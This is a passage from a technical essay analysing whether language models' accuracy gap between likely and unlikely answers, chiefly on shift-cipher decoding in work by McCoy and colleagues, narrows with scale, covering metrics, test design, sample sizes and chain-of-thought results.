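The gap in percentage points rises and then falls. The log-odds difference shrinks to about an eighth of its original size, even though the ratio of token errors stays constant. Errors in real models aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, a shrinking log-odds difference between whole sentences is weak evidence that a model's individual word choices depend less on probability.

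Several researchers have replied that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' accuracy during training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy improved only after the model's prediction error on text fell below a threshold. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, which varies continuously. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps "evaporate" under better metrics and cites modular arithmetic as one task where they remain.

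*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition, starting from many random initializations. The models' scores still formed separate clusters when the paper replaced exact match with the prediction error on the worst token in each answer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

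Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, as their claim was about abilities that earlier papers had reported. An accuracy gap that closes abruptly could therefore mean that a model has learned the exact rule, as in the modular addition experiment, or only that it has crossed the steep part of an exact-match curve. Token-level scores can help distinguish the two.

### Building likely and unlikely sentences

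The two sets of sentences should differ only in probability, or even a good measure is of little use. McCoy and colleagues took their ordinary sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. On June 16, 2023, they downloaded its 50 newest articles, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They used GPT-2 to find the most surprising token in each sentence, and ranked the sentences by how surprising that token was. They chose the 100 least surprising sentences that had no grammatical errors, no unusual names and no mention of violence, death or sex.

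To make the medium-probability sentences, the researchers used RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks. They blanked out one token at a time, from left to right, and sampled a replacement from the RoBERTa predictions that fell outside the top 90% of cumulative probability but inside the top 95%. This gave words that were surprising but still possible. Each replacement had to have the same number of characters as the original token, and the finished sentence had to have the same number of tokens as the original sentence. The procedure didn't always produce grammatical text, so the researchers usually generated 20 versions of each sentence and chose the most surprising grammatical one by hand.

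When they shuffled words for the low-probability set, they left the first and last words in place to avoid misplaced capitals and punctuation. They also made a targeted set, which contains the "owl" sentence, by replacing one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word at most two edits away.

Shuffling a sentence changes its probability, but it also destroys the grammar and most of the meaning. It may also lead a model to repair the sentence. When GPT-4 had to move the articles in one scrambled sentence, it added the word "flew" and rearranged much of the rest into something closer to English.

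The shuffled sentences in the low set contain exactly the same words as the medium ones, so word frequency can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. Between the high and medium sets, the words change but the grammar stays intact. Earlier evidence suggested that larger models rely less on word frequency and more on longer sequences. If so, the difference between high and medium could narrow with scale while the difference between medium and low widens. Reporting only the gap between high and low would hide these opposite changes, so researchers should report accuracy on all three sets.

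The targeted set gives the cleanest comparison because only one word changes. That word can look like a typo, so the prompt should tell the model to keep odd words. This would help distinguish a model that can't decode odd words from one that can but corrects them.

### Whose probabilities to use

GPT-2 is a convenient common reference for measuring how likely an answer is, and anyone can reproduce its scores. But it dates from 2019, so it will underestimate the likelihood of phrases that have become common since then.

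Each model's own probabilities are closer to the prior in the Bayesian account, but using them would measure how sensitive a model is to its own prior rather than whether its gap narrows on the same sentences. GPT-2 puts the high and medium sets 27.9 natural-log units apart. Suppose a smaller model agrees with GPT-2, a larger model puts the sets 35 units apart, and both have a log-odds gap of 2. The larger model is less sensitive per unit of its own log probability (0.057 against 0.072), but its gap on these sentences is no narrower, because its sharper prior offsets its lower sensitivity.

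To test whether the gap narrows as models grow, it makes sense to use the same sentences and the same measure of likelihood for every model. Each model's own token probabilities can then help explain the result. These are available for open models, but companies often withhold them for closed models.

### Different tokenizers and unknown sizes

A tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens, often breaks rare words into several pieces. Unless researchers control for token counts, unlikely answers would tend to contain more tokens, giving the model more chances to make a mistake. McCoy and colleagues matched token counts under the tokenizer shared by the GPT models, and noted that a model with a different tokenizer would need new datasets. To compare models from different developers, researchers could keep only sentences whose token counts match under every tokenizer, or include each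 model's token counts in the regression.

Another worry is that tokenization might prevent a model from identifying the letters in a word. McCoy and colleagues tested both GPT models on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. Their failures on ciphers are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to spell.

If a company doesn't disclose a model's size, the regression could use the model's prediction error on a shared text instead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* shows that this error can reveal patterns in how abilities develop. But it can't separate the effect of size from the effects of data and training method.

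Open models don't completely remove this problem. Hu and Frank report that Gemma's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 6 trillion tokens and its 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with the effect of training data. They also tested the Pythia family, which avoids this.

### What a score of zero can hide

McCoy and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but left them out of the main experiments because both scored 0% on most of the tasks, so their results showed no trend. Gemini 1.0, which they included, scored 0% on shift ciphers at every level of output probability.

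Small models that can't decode anything have an accuracy gap of zero because they get no answers right, whether likely or unlikely. Their priors may still determine every word of their output, so a gap of zero doesn't show that they are unaffected by output probability or that the effect appears only with scale.

Log-odds don't help with these results either, because an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. Hu and Frank had to leave a small model out of one graph for this reason. When a model scored zero throughout a condition, McCoy and colleagues sometimes added a weak statistical assumption that extreme effects are improbable. This keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend heavily on the assumption.

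### How much 100 items can show

Most conditions in McCoy and colleagues' experiments had 100 items, though some had more, such as the acronym task with 1,000. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N). GPT-4's accuracies of 51% and 13% on rot-13 therefore have standard errors of 5.0 and 3.4 percentage points. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 38-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval from roughly 26 to 50, well above zero.

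It is much harder to tell whether the gap has changed. If a second model had similar scores, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 17 points, or 1 log-odds unit. Even if scale halved GPT-4's sensitivity, the experiment might barely detect the change. Researchers would need around 800 items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a log-odds unit. Testing both models on the same sentences and analyzing the results in pairs could reduce that number.

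The problem is worse when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The weak model in the constructed example has a true accuracy of 0.7% on unlikely answers, so it would get none of 100 right about half the time. The usual formula would then give a standard error of zero, as if the accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on this formula for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a score of 0 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

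### Writing an answer or choosing between two

Researchers can give a model the coded message and compare the probabilities it assigns to two fixed answers, one ending in "own" and the other in "owl", instead of asking it to write the decoded sentence. Some tests of inverse scaling, where performance falls as models grow, use fixed options this way.

The measured gap can depend on whether the model has to write the answer or choose between two options. A model might be unable to decode rot-13 at all but give "own" a much higher probability than "owl" in this sentence. If it has to write the answer, it gets both versions wrong, so there is no gap. If it has to choose, it picks "own" every time, scoring 100% when "own" is correct and 0% when "owl" is, a gap of 100 points. Results from the two methods therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same curve.

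Having to write an answer rather than choose one also hurts small models more than large ones. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as completing number patterns, where the models either produced the missing digits or chose among given answers. In most model families, the log-odds advantage of choosing shrank as models got larger. Requiring written answers could therefore push small models' accuracy close to zero and hide a gap that fixed options would reveal. But written answers are closer to how people use these models.

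Researchers can also measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer without asking it to write or choose anything. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause*, using physics problems that contained irrelevant details. In one problem about kinetic energy, they changed the floor area of the laboratory, which didn't affect the answer, from 10 to 80 square meters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, answered correctly each time, but the log probability of the correct answer fell by 1.03, so its probability fell by almost two thirds.

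A cipher test could use the same method to detect sensitivity even when the model writes every answer correctly. A perfect decoder would give the correct sentence a probability of 1 whether it ended in "own" or "owl". However, log probabilities also have a ceiling, at zero, so the differences would still shrink for a strong model. Converting the probabilities to log-odds would help.

### A specification for a fair test

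A fair test would use at least one family of open models trained on the same text, in four or more sizes. A pilot study should find versions of the task, such as shorter messages or more familiar ciphers, on which neighboring sizes score between about 10% and 90% on both likely and unlikely answers. One version probably won't suit the whole family, so the researchers would need several levels of difficulty, with each pair of neighboring sizes sharing at least one.

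The test should include around 800 matched pairs at each level, with the members of each pair differing in one word. Researchers should check the token counts for every tokenizer. Scrambled sentences could form a separate condition. Researchers should use one fixed model to score the probabilities of all the answers, and should repeat the test with several prompts, including one with an instruction to preserve odd words.

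The main score should be based on the models' written answers, with the critical word marked as correct, regularized or wrong in some other way. For open models, the researchers should also record the probability of the correct word given the coded message and the correct preceding words. The regression should cover all the models, include the interaction between model size and probability, and adjust for the difficulty of each pair.

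Researchers should publish each model's accuracy on likely and unlikely correct answers, so that readers can calculate whichever gap they care about. They should decide before running the test what will count as narrowing. A cautious rule would require the gap to fall in both percentage points and log-odds, at a difficulty where neither model's accuracy is near the floor or ceiling. It would also require the probabilities of the critical words to show the same trend.

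## Shift ciphers decoded in a single answer

Rot-13 decoding is a good test of the accuracy gap because the coded messages are about equally strange whether the correct answer is likely or unlikely. McCoy and colleagues had each model write the decoded sentence with no intermediate steps. The prompt explained the cipher, so the models didn't have to identify it. It then showed "Stay here!" next to its coded form, "Fgnl urer!", and gave a new coded sentence to decode. The example made clear that capitalization and punctuation stay the same.

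The researchers used the three sets of 100 sentences described earlier and scored answers by exact match, ignoring any quotation marks around them. They removed randomness from token selection by setting the temperature to 0, so each model always output the token it assigned the highest probability.

The 2023 preprint covers the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the journal version, McCoy and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the sizes of theirs. The two GPT models are the only pair from one developer, so any conclusion about scale has to rest mainly on them.

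### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. GPT-3.5 decoded only 21% of the likely sentences, so its gap was at most 21 points, and the raw gap grew by at least 17 points between the two models. This growth is unlikely to be due to chance. Even at the 17-point minimum, which assumes GPT-3.5 decoded none of the unlikely sentences, a 95% interval for the growth runs from about 3 to 31 points.

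GPT-4's larger gap doesn't show that it is more sensitive to output probability. Its scores on likely and unlikely sentences are 1.94 log-odds units apart. A model with the same sensitivity that decoded 21% of likely sentences would decode 3.7% of unlikely ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap could therefore have more than doubled without any change in sensitivity, because GPT-4's accuracy had risen further above zero.

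To find out whether that happened, we need GPT-3.5's score on unlikely sentences. McCoy and colleagues plot this score but don't give the number in the text, though readers can calculate it from the models' responses on GitHub. The table shows what three possible scores would imply. The last column estimates how many times more often the model gets a token wrong in an unlikely sentence than in a likely one, assuming that errors are independent and every sentence has the average length of 19.7 tokens.

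| Model | Unlikely sentences decoded | Gap | Log-odds difference | Ratio of token errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, supposing 1% | 1% | 20 points | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5, supposing 4% | 4% | 17 points | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, supposing 8% | 8% | 13 points | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, as measured | 13% | 38 points | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If GPT-3.5 scored 8%, the gap widened by all three measures. If it scored 4%, the log-odds difference stayed about the same, and if it scored 1%, that difference shrank a lot while the ratio of token errors hardly changed. Only a few correctly decoded sentences separate these scores. Even with GPT-3.5's exact score, the comparison between the two models' log-odds differences would have a margin of error of more than one unit, so this experiment is too small to show how the gap changed.

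The gap is real in both models, since the regressions mentioned earlier also controlled for message length and the probability of the coded text. The programming interface doesn't seem to be the cause either, since brief tests suggested that GPT-4 also had trouble with shift ciphers on its chat website. In practice, the accuracy gap between ordinary and scrambled messages grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but we can't tell whether GPT-4 relied more on probability.

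### One changed word

In the targeted set from McCoy and colleagues, each sentence is ordinary except for one unlikely word. This set allows a more precise test of the Bayesian account, which predicts which mistake the model will make as well as how often it will make one. The model should replace the unlikely word with the likely one, giving what the researchers call a regularized answer.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did this more often than they gave the correct answer. That was true when the researchers compared whole sentences, and also when they looked only at the changed word and ignored errors elsewhere. Some of GPT-4's regularized answers were:

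| Correct text | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| their names were chanted for security reasons | their names were changed for security reasons |
| we need to collaborate with otters | we need to collaborate with others |
| a very beige responsibility | a very big responsibility |
| I will not give up even for a monument | I will not give up even for a moment |

In terms of the earlier example with "come" and "code", when the model wrote one of the two words, it more often wrote the one favored by the prior than the one favored by the likelihood, even though GPT-4 decoded half of the ordinary rot-13 sentences perfectly. Some of the answers favored by the prior may be deliberate corrections rather than misreadings, since the prompt asked for the "original text" and included no instruction to keep odd words.

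GPT-4 seems to have recognized whole words or large pieces of words, which makes it easy to replace a rare word with a common one that looks similar. "Monument" has eight letters in rot-13, but GPT-4 answered "moment", which has six. A system that converted one letter at a time might get letters wrong, but it wouldn't lose two of them.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes did not make the text more likely. In one ordinary sentence, it changed the "independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" to the "impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis". In another, it correctly kept the odd phrase "mail challenge" but changed "relationship" to "relationships", which made the sentence ungrammatical. Such mistakes come from poor reading, and a strong prior should have helped to prevent them, so GPT-4 still had plenty of room to produce more likely text.

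The changed words show that regularization persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They don't show whether it weakened, because "more often than the correct answer" could mean anything from a narrow majority to nearly every case. In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues make this statement only about the two GPT models, although they tested five. Claude 3 may have regularized less, but the statement alone doesn't establish that.

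### Models that decoded almost nothing

Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0% on shift ciphers at every level of answer probability, which is a clear floor effect. On the four other tasks in the same comparison, such as putting reversed sentences back in order, it did significantly better when the answer was likely.

Llama 3's accuracy was near 0% on every shift cipher, so the gap between its accuracy on likely and unlikely sentences can only be a few percentage points. McCoy and colleagues still found that output probability significantly affected its rot-13 decoding, which means that its few successes were concentrated among the likelier sentences.

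When Gemini, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are ordered by their accuracy on likely sentences, the gap rises from zero to a few points, then to at most 21 and finally to 38. Much of this rise would have happened anyway, because a model with near-zero accuracy on likely sentences has little room for a gap. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that better models have larger gaps.

### Which of the 25 ciphers the models had learned

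There are 25 possible shift ciphers, and the same method decodes all of them, so a model that had learned the general rule should do about equally well on each. McCoy and colleagues tested this by encoding their 100 likely sentences with every shift from 1 to 25 and telling the model which shift they had used.

GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the sentences in rot-13 and none in any other cipher. GPT-4 decoded 82% in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about half in rot-13, but less than 3% in each of the others. GPT-4 decoded only 2% in rot-2 even though it did well on rot-1 and rot-3, so it can't have been using a general method of counting letters.

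The three successful shifts were the most frequent in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' training data. Rot-1 is the obvious choice for explaining how a shift cipher works. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers on codes have used it ever since. Rot-13 is the convention on internet forums.

But frequency doesn't explain everything, because rot-13 was by far the most common of the three and GPT-4 did worst on it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4. Rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while rot-13 appears mostly in forum posts. Explanations might also teach a model much more per example, because they usually print the coded message beside its translation, while forum spoilers often have no translation.

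GPT-4 learned two ciphers beyond the one that GPT-3.5 could partly decode. This looks like the pattern Huang and colleagues found with invented tasks, in which larger models learned tasks too rare for smaller ones. But GPT-4 learned the ciphers as separate skills, without the rule that connects them. This helps explain why it still had an accuracy gap, since only an exact rule would make it irrelevant how likely the answer is.

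Testing GPT-4 on unlikely sentences in rot-1 would separate reading ability from the strength of the prior. GPT-4 read rot-1 much better than rot-13, but its prior over English sentences was the same in both cases. If its sensitivity stayed at 1.94 log-odds units, it should decode about 40% of unlikely sentences in rot-1, 42 points below its accuracy on likely ones. A much higher score would mean that better reading also reduces the sensitivity. The test of all 25 shifts used only likely sentences, so it doesn't show whether the sensitivity changes.

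### Claude 3 and the rarer shifts

Unlike the other four models, Claude 3 Opus did well on some of the rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that its decoding method was more general. That inference is reasonable because a model is unlikely to have seen enough examples of several rare ciphers to learn each one separately. Its success suggests that it learned something about shifting letters that applies across ciphers.

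The model had not learned the exact rule. Its accuracy still peaked at rot-13 and was significantly higher there than on rot-12, which requires the same kind of work. Output probability also significantly affected its rot-13 decoding, so its more general method did not remove the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

The article plots Claude 3's accuracy at each level of probability but doesn't print the figures, so it is hard to tell whether its gap was smaller than GPT-4's. Statistical significance doesn't settle this, because a significant effect can be large or small. A smaller gap for Claude 3 would support the idea that learning a general rule weakens the influence of the prior. It would be much weaker evidence about scale, because neither company has published its model's size.

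### When the answer is a famous quotation

On ciphers that GPT-4 couldn't decode, its wrong answers had little to do with the message. Besides the line from *Hamlet*, its rot-10 answers included a saying about excellence being a habit, often attributed to Aristotle, and a version of the quick brown fox sentence with sheep in the background.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a nearly flat likelihood, which makes the output depend mostly on the prior. Famous quotations are among the most probable sentences of their length because they appear word for word in so many places. A temperature of 0 probably also contributes. Once a model has written the first few words of a well-known line, the next word is almost certain, so a model that always takes the most probable token tends to continue the quotation.

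The likelihood was not completely flat, though. In rot-12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Both sentences have nine words, with a comma after the first, and their first four words match in length. In rot-8, a message beginning "But this time," became "Say what you, think and then be silent." The misplaced comma matches the one after the third word of the coded message. GPT-4 was evidently using the spaces and punctuation, which a shift cipher leaves unchanged, and filling in the rest with fluent English.

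A general preference for common text can't explain some of the errors in rot-2. For example, GPT-4 replaced "decision" with the much rarer word "decryption", and a sentence about how a city council worked became one about how a code breaker worked. McCoy and colleagues think the instructions, which were about ciphers and decoding, made related words more likely in the answer.

This is a problem for measuring output probability with a separate model such as GPT-2. GPT-2 scores the answer without the instructions, so it would rate "decision" as the likelier word. But the probabilities that compete with the coded message in the model doing the decoding also depend on the prompt. The two measures will usually agree, as with "owl" and "own", but an experiment whose sentences happened to be about codes or secrets could give misleading results.

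The type of error also indicates how well a model decodes a cipher, even when its accuracy is zero. A model that answers with famous lines has decoded very little of the message, while one that writes "others" for "otters" has decoded nearly all of it. Sorting small models' wrong answers by type would show progress that exact-match scores miss.

### Tests on newer models

All of these single-answer results come from models of 2023 and early 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, compares them with results from OpenAI's o1-preview, but that model works through a hidden chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on the probability of the output. *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (McCoy and Zhou, 2025), a poster, repeats the original findings and adds no new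 models.

More recent work with ciphers has mostly had other aims. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) used them to create languages that no model could have seen in training. They replaced each letter of text in ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, with another according to a random but fixed key. They then asked GPT-5.1 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to translate between the disguised languages and English.

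The models couldn't undo the cipher, even with step-by-step instructions. When GPT-5.1 received only the disguised text, it produced translations unrelated to the original. Dictionary entries, sample translations and grammar notes helped somewhat, but even then only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible mark. As with GPT-4's quotations, the sentences were fluent, but the model had trouble making them match the input.

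Bafna and colleagues chose this cipher because it is hard to break. A shift cipher has 25 possible keys, while a random substitution has vastly more, so GPT-5.1's failure doesn't mean it would fail on rot-13. Their translation experiments also don't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so they can't show whether the accuracy gap has changed since GPT-4. The three models are also too different to show the effect of size.

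Repeating the rot-13 experiment on current models would be inexpensive, but the old sentences are no longer ideal because they have been on GitHub since 2023, along with the correct answers, and newer models may have been trained on them. This matters most for the scrambled sentences. A model that had memorized them would assign them a much higher probability than GPT-2 does, and its accuracy gap could shrink even if it still had low accuracy on other unlikely text. A new test should therefore use newly written sentences at every level of probability.

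## Shift ciphers decoded letter by letter

A model that gives only the decoded message has no room to work out the letters one at a time. Researchers can provide that room by asking for a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. To decode "fgnl" from rot-13, for example, the model writes that F becomes S, G becomes T, N becomes A and L becomes Y, then joins the letters into "stay".

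Decoding letter by letter ought to remove the accuracy gap. Each step follows a short, fixed rule, because the coded letter and the shift determine the answer. A cipher has only 26 of these rules, and they are the same for "own" and "owl". Once the model has written the decoded letters, it only has to copy them in order.

But output probability could still have an effect at two points. When the model decodes a letter, its choice can depend on the letters it has already written, so after S, T and A it may favor Y even if the next coded letter stands for Z. When it then writes the finished word, which it may do in tokens several letters long, it might write a familiar word instead of copying letters that spell something strange.

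### Seven-letter words in 25 ciphers

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on single words instead of sentences. They made each word by joining a three-letter token that can begin a word to a four-letter token that can continue one. All the answers, even the strange-looking ones, therefore had seven letters and two tokens under GPT-4's tokenizer.

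GPT-2 again supplied the output probabilities. Each is the probability that GPT-2 gave to the word and a closing quotation mark after the text *The word is "*. The closing mark shows that the word has ended. Without it, the probability of "mariner" would include that of "mariners".

They then formed five groups of words at evenly spaced log probabilities. The most likely group included "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least likely contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". Each group had 100 words for testing the models and another 50 for checking the statistical analysis. Encoding the test words with all 25 shifts gave 12,500 coded words for each prompt.

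The four prompts differed in what the model had to write. All of them explained the task and included one worked example.

| Prompt | What the model writes | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the decoded word | 0% on most shifts |
| Text steps | Each coded letter with its decoded letter, then the word | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic steps | Each letter's position in the alphabet, a subtraction and the resulting letter, then the word | Higher than with text steps |
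| Number sequence | The same subtraction on a list of numbers, with no letters anywhere | Almost perfect |

In the number task, "fgnl" becomes "5,6,13,11", counting A as 0. The model subtracts 13 from each number, adds 26 if the result is negative, and should get "18,19,0,24", the numbers for "stay". GPT-4 made few mistakes, and most were unfinished answers. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the reasoning ability to decode the ciphers nearly perfectly. If written steps had made it follow the rule exactly, it would have done equally well on letters.

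That conclusion about the arithmetic is fair, but the number task removes two possible difficulties. The model no longer has to convert between letters and numbers, and there is no familiar answer it might give in place of the correct one, since "18,19,0,24" is hardly more natural than "18,19,0,25". We can't tell from the near-perfect score which of these difficulties caused the errors on words. The arithmetic prompt is a closer comparison because it uses the same subtraction and lists the position of every letter. With that prompt, GPT-4 still did best on shifts of 13, 1, 3 and 2, the most common ones, although every shift uses the same calculation.

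The improvement depended on GPT-4 writing out each decoded letter. When the researchers told it to write an asterisk in place of each letter, its performance fell back to about the level of the standard prompt. Telling it to think of the right letter without writing it down didn't help. Many of its answers were then high-probability words related to the instructions, such as "encryption" and "decoded", much like its guesses on ciphers it couldn't decode in a single answer.

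The worked example mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random wrong letters, or when it demonstrated rot-14 but was paired with a description of rot-13. GPT-4 seems to have learned how to lay out the steps from the example, and the rule itself from its training.

### Separating probability, memory and noise

Shift ciphers are useful because different ways of decoding them would produce different patterns of accuracy across the 25 shifts. As in the single-answer test, a system that applied an exact rule would do equally well on all of them, while one that had memorized ciphers would do better on common shifts. If a system counts through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes, its accuracy should fall as it has to count more places. If it relies on output probability, it should do better on likely words at every shift.

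GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. To separate them, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b₁ × log P(output) + b₂ × log P(input) + b₃ × shift frequency + b₄ × shift + b₅ × min(shift, 26 − shift)

Shift frequency is how often each cipher appears in C4, the collection of web text used earlier. The last term is the smallest number of places the model must count. For example, a shift of 25 can be undone by counting 25 places backward or one place forward. Output probability, shift frequency and both measures of distance were each significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵). So the advantage of likely words isn't a by-product of easier or more familiar ciphers.

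Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as the shift approached 25, which suggests that GPT-4 could count in either direction. But it sometimes confused the two directions, as in rot-20, where it moved some letters 6 places back instead of 20 places back or 6 places forward. These mistakes are unrelated to how likely the decoded word is.

Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's rot-13 accuracy fell from 30% at temperature 0 to 0.33% at temperature 1, where the model chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The drop is another sign of noise, because random sampling wouldn't hurt a model that gave the correct letter a probability of 1. The 30% is hard to reconcile with their other rot-13 scores, which were 70% for the likeliest words and 26% for nonsense. If it is an average over all five groups, the three middle groups must have averaged only 18%,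 which is lower than the score for nonsense.

The evidence for memorization rests mostly on rot-13. Rot-1 and rot-3 are common but require little counting, so high accuracy on them could come from memorization or counting. Rot-13 requires the most counting, but accuracy jumped there. Confusion about direction might explain part of the jump. Moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter, so a model that confuses the directions will get rot-12 wrong but rot-13 right.

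Memory probably still plays a role, because GPT-4's final answers were more accurate in rot-13 than in rot-4 (70% against 53%) even though its letter steps were no better. It wrote all seven letters correctly for 16% of the likeliest words in rot-13 and 26% in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to the answer in rot-13, one through the written letters and one directly from the coded word.

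Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) found in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* that newer and much smaller models also favor particular shifts. They gave random strings to Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and to a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion, then measured how much probability each model gave to every shift from 0 to 25. The strings had no meaning, so no shift was a better answer than any other, but all three models had clear favorites. The larger Gemma model strongly preferred a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. These preferences are a prior over ciphers rather than over decoded words, so they don't show whether the models have an accuracy gap, but they do show why an experiment has to separate the effect of a preferred shift from the effect of a likely answer.

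### From seven correct letters to a wrong word

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote with its final word in two ciphers. The counts below are out of 100 words in each column, and "likely" and "nonsense" are the two extreme groups.

| | Rot-4, likely | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, likely | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters right, final word right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
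| All letters right, final word wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Some letter wrong, final word right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Some letter wrong, final word wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |
| **Total with all letters right** | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total with final word right** | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

Nearly all of the bias arises when GPT-4 joins the decoded letters into a word. The accuracy gap in the final answers is 45 percentage points for rot-4 and 44 for rot-13, while the gap in the letter steps is only 5 points for rot-4 and zero for rot-13. With 100 words per group, the test could have missed a letter-level gap of around 10 points, but a gap of that size would be far too small to explain the difference in final answers.

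Most of the gap exists because GPT-4 repaired more of its mistakes on likely words. In rot-13, it got at least one letter wrong in 84 of the words in each group, but still gave the right answer for 55 of those likely words and only 19 of the nonsense ones. This difference accounts for 36 of the 44 points. A model can use its knowledge of English to guess "mariner" from "marimer", but that knowledge doesn't help with "xcbrouw".

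The 19 repaired nonsense words are also odd, because a preference for likely text couldn't have produced them. Rot-4 had only one such word. This fits the idea that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 directly, and did so to correct some of the letters it had written.

GPT-4 also sometimes decoded every letter correctly and then gave the wrong word as its final answer. Across the two ciphers, this happened with 23 of the 37 nonsense words it had decoded correctly, compared with 8 of the 42 likely words. Some of these changes may have been deliberate, since a string like "levjspx" looks like a decoding mistake, and it was usually reasonable for GPT-4 to treat it as one. If GPT-4 had always copied its decoded letters exactly, the rot-13 accuracy gap would have disappeared, but its accuracy on likely words would have dropped from 70% to 16%.

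In three of the table's four columns, GPT-4's final accuracy was higher than it would have been if the model had joined its letters as written. Prabhakar and colleagues write that it was generally lower. The line they plot for the letter steps may count single letters rather than whole words, since their poster about the study describes the individual steps as usually correct. If GPT-4 got 77% of letters right and its errors were independent, it would get all seven letters of a word right only 16% of the time. The table's counts are the better guide because they follow the same words from the letter steps to the final answer.

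GPT-4's answer can have little connection to the decoding steps it writes out. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, through its chat website, to decode a rot-10 message whose correct decoding begins with "Those". GPT-4 started decoding letter by letter without being told to, and the five letters it worked through spelled "Aimwe". It then wrote that the same pattern gave a sentence beginning "After you understand the method". That sentence was fluent English, but it followed from neither the coded message nor the five letters.

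### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with written steps

In their 2023 preprint, McCoy and colleagues had already tried having both GPT models write out their steps, using the sentences from their single-answer test. One prompt added "Make sure to think step by step". Another showed a full letter-by-letter decoding of "Stay here!", with numbered lines for the space and the exclamation mark. They had expected the models to do best by shifting every letter in the sentence back one place in the alphabet, then repeating, but decoding one letter at a time worked better in informal trials.

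Both prompts could substantially improve decoding, but both models still did better on likely sentences. For GPT-4, output probability had a significant effect with every prompt (p < 10⁻⁷ for the basic and step-by-step prompts, p < 10⁻⁸ for letter by letter). The difference between common and rare ciphers became less consistent. With letter-by-letter decoding, GPT-4 was still better on rot-13 than on rot-12, but no longer significantly better than on rot-2 (p = 0.22).

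Writing out the steps appeared to make encoding less accurate. In encoding, the correct answer is always gibberish, so a model that has trouble joining letters into unlikely text should struggle with every sentence. That would explain the result, though McCoy and colleagues didn't compare the letters encoded in the steps with the final answers.

The effect persisted in the stronger model, but it is unclear whether it grew or shrank, because McCoy and colleagues again plot the accuracies without giving exact figures and report significance tests only for GPT-4. With those figures, the comparison could have provided some evidence about scale, since both models come from the same developer.

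### What a larger model would have to do better

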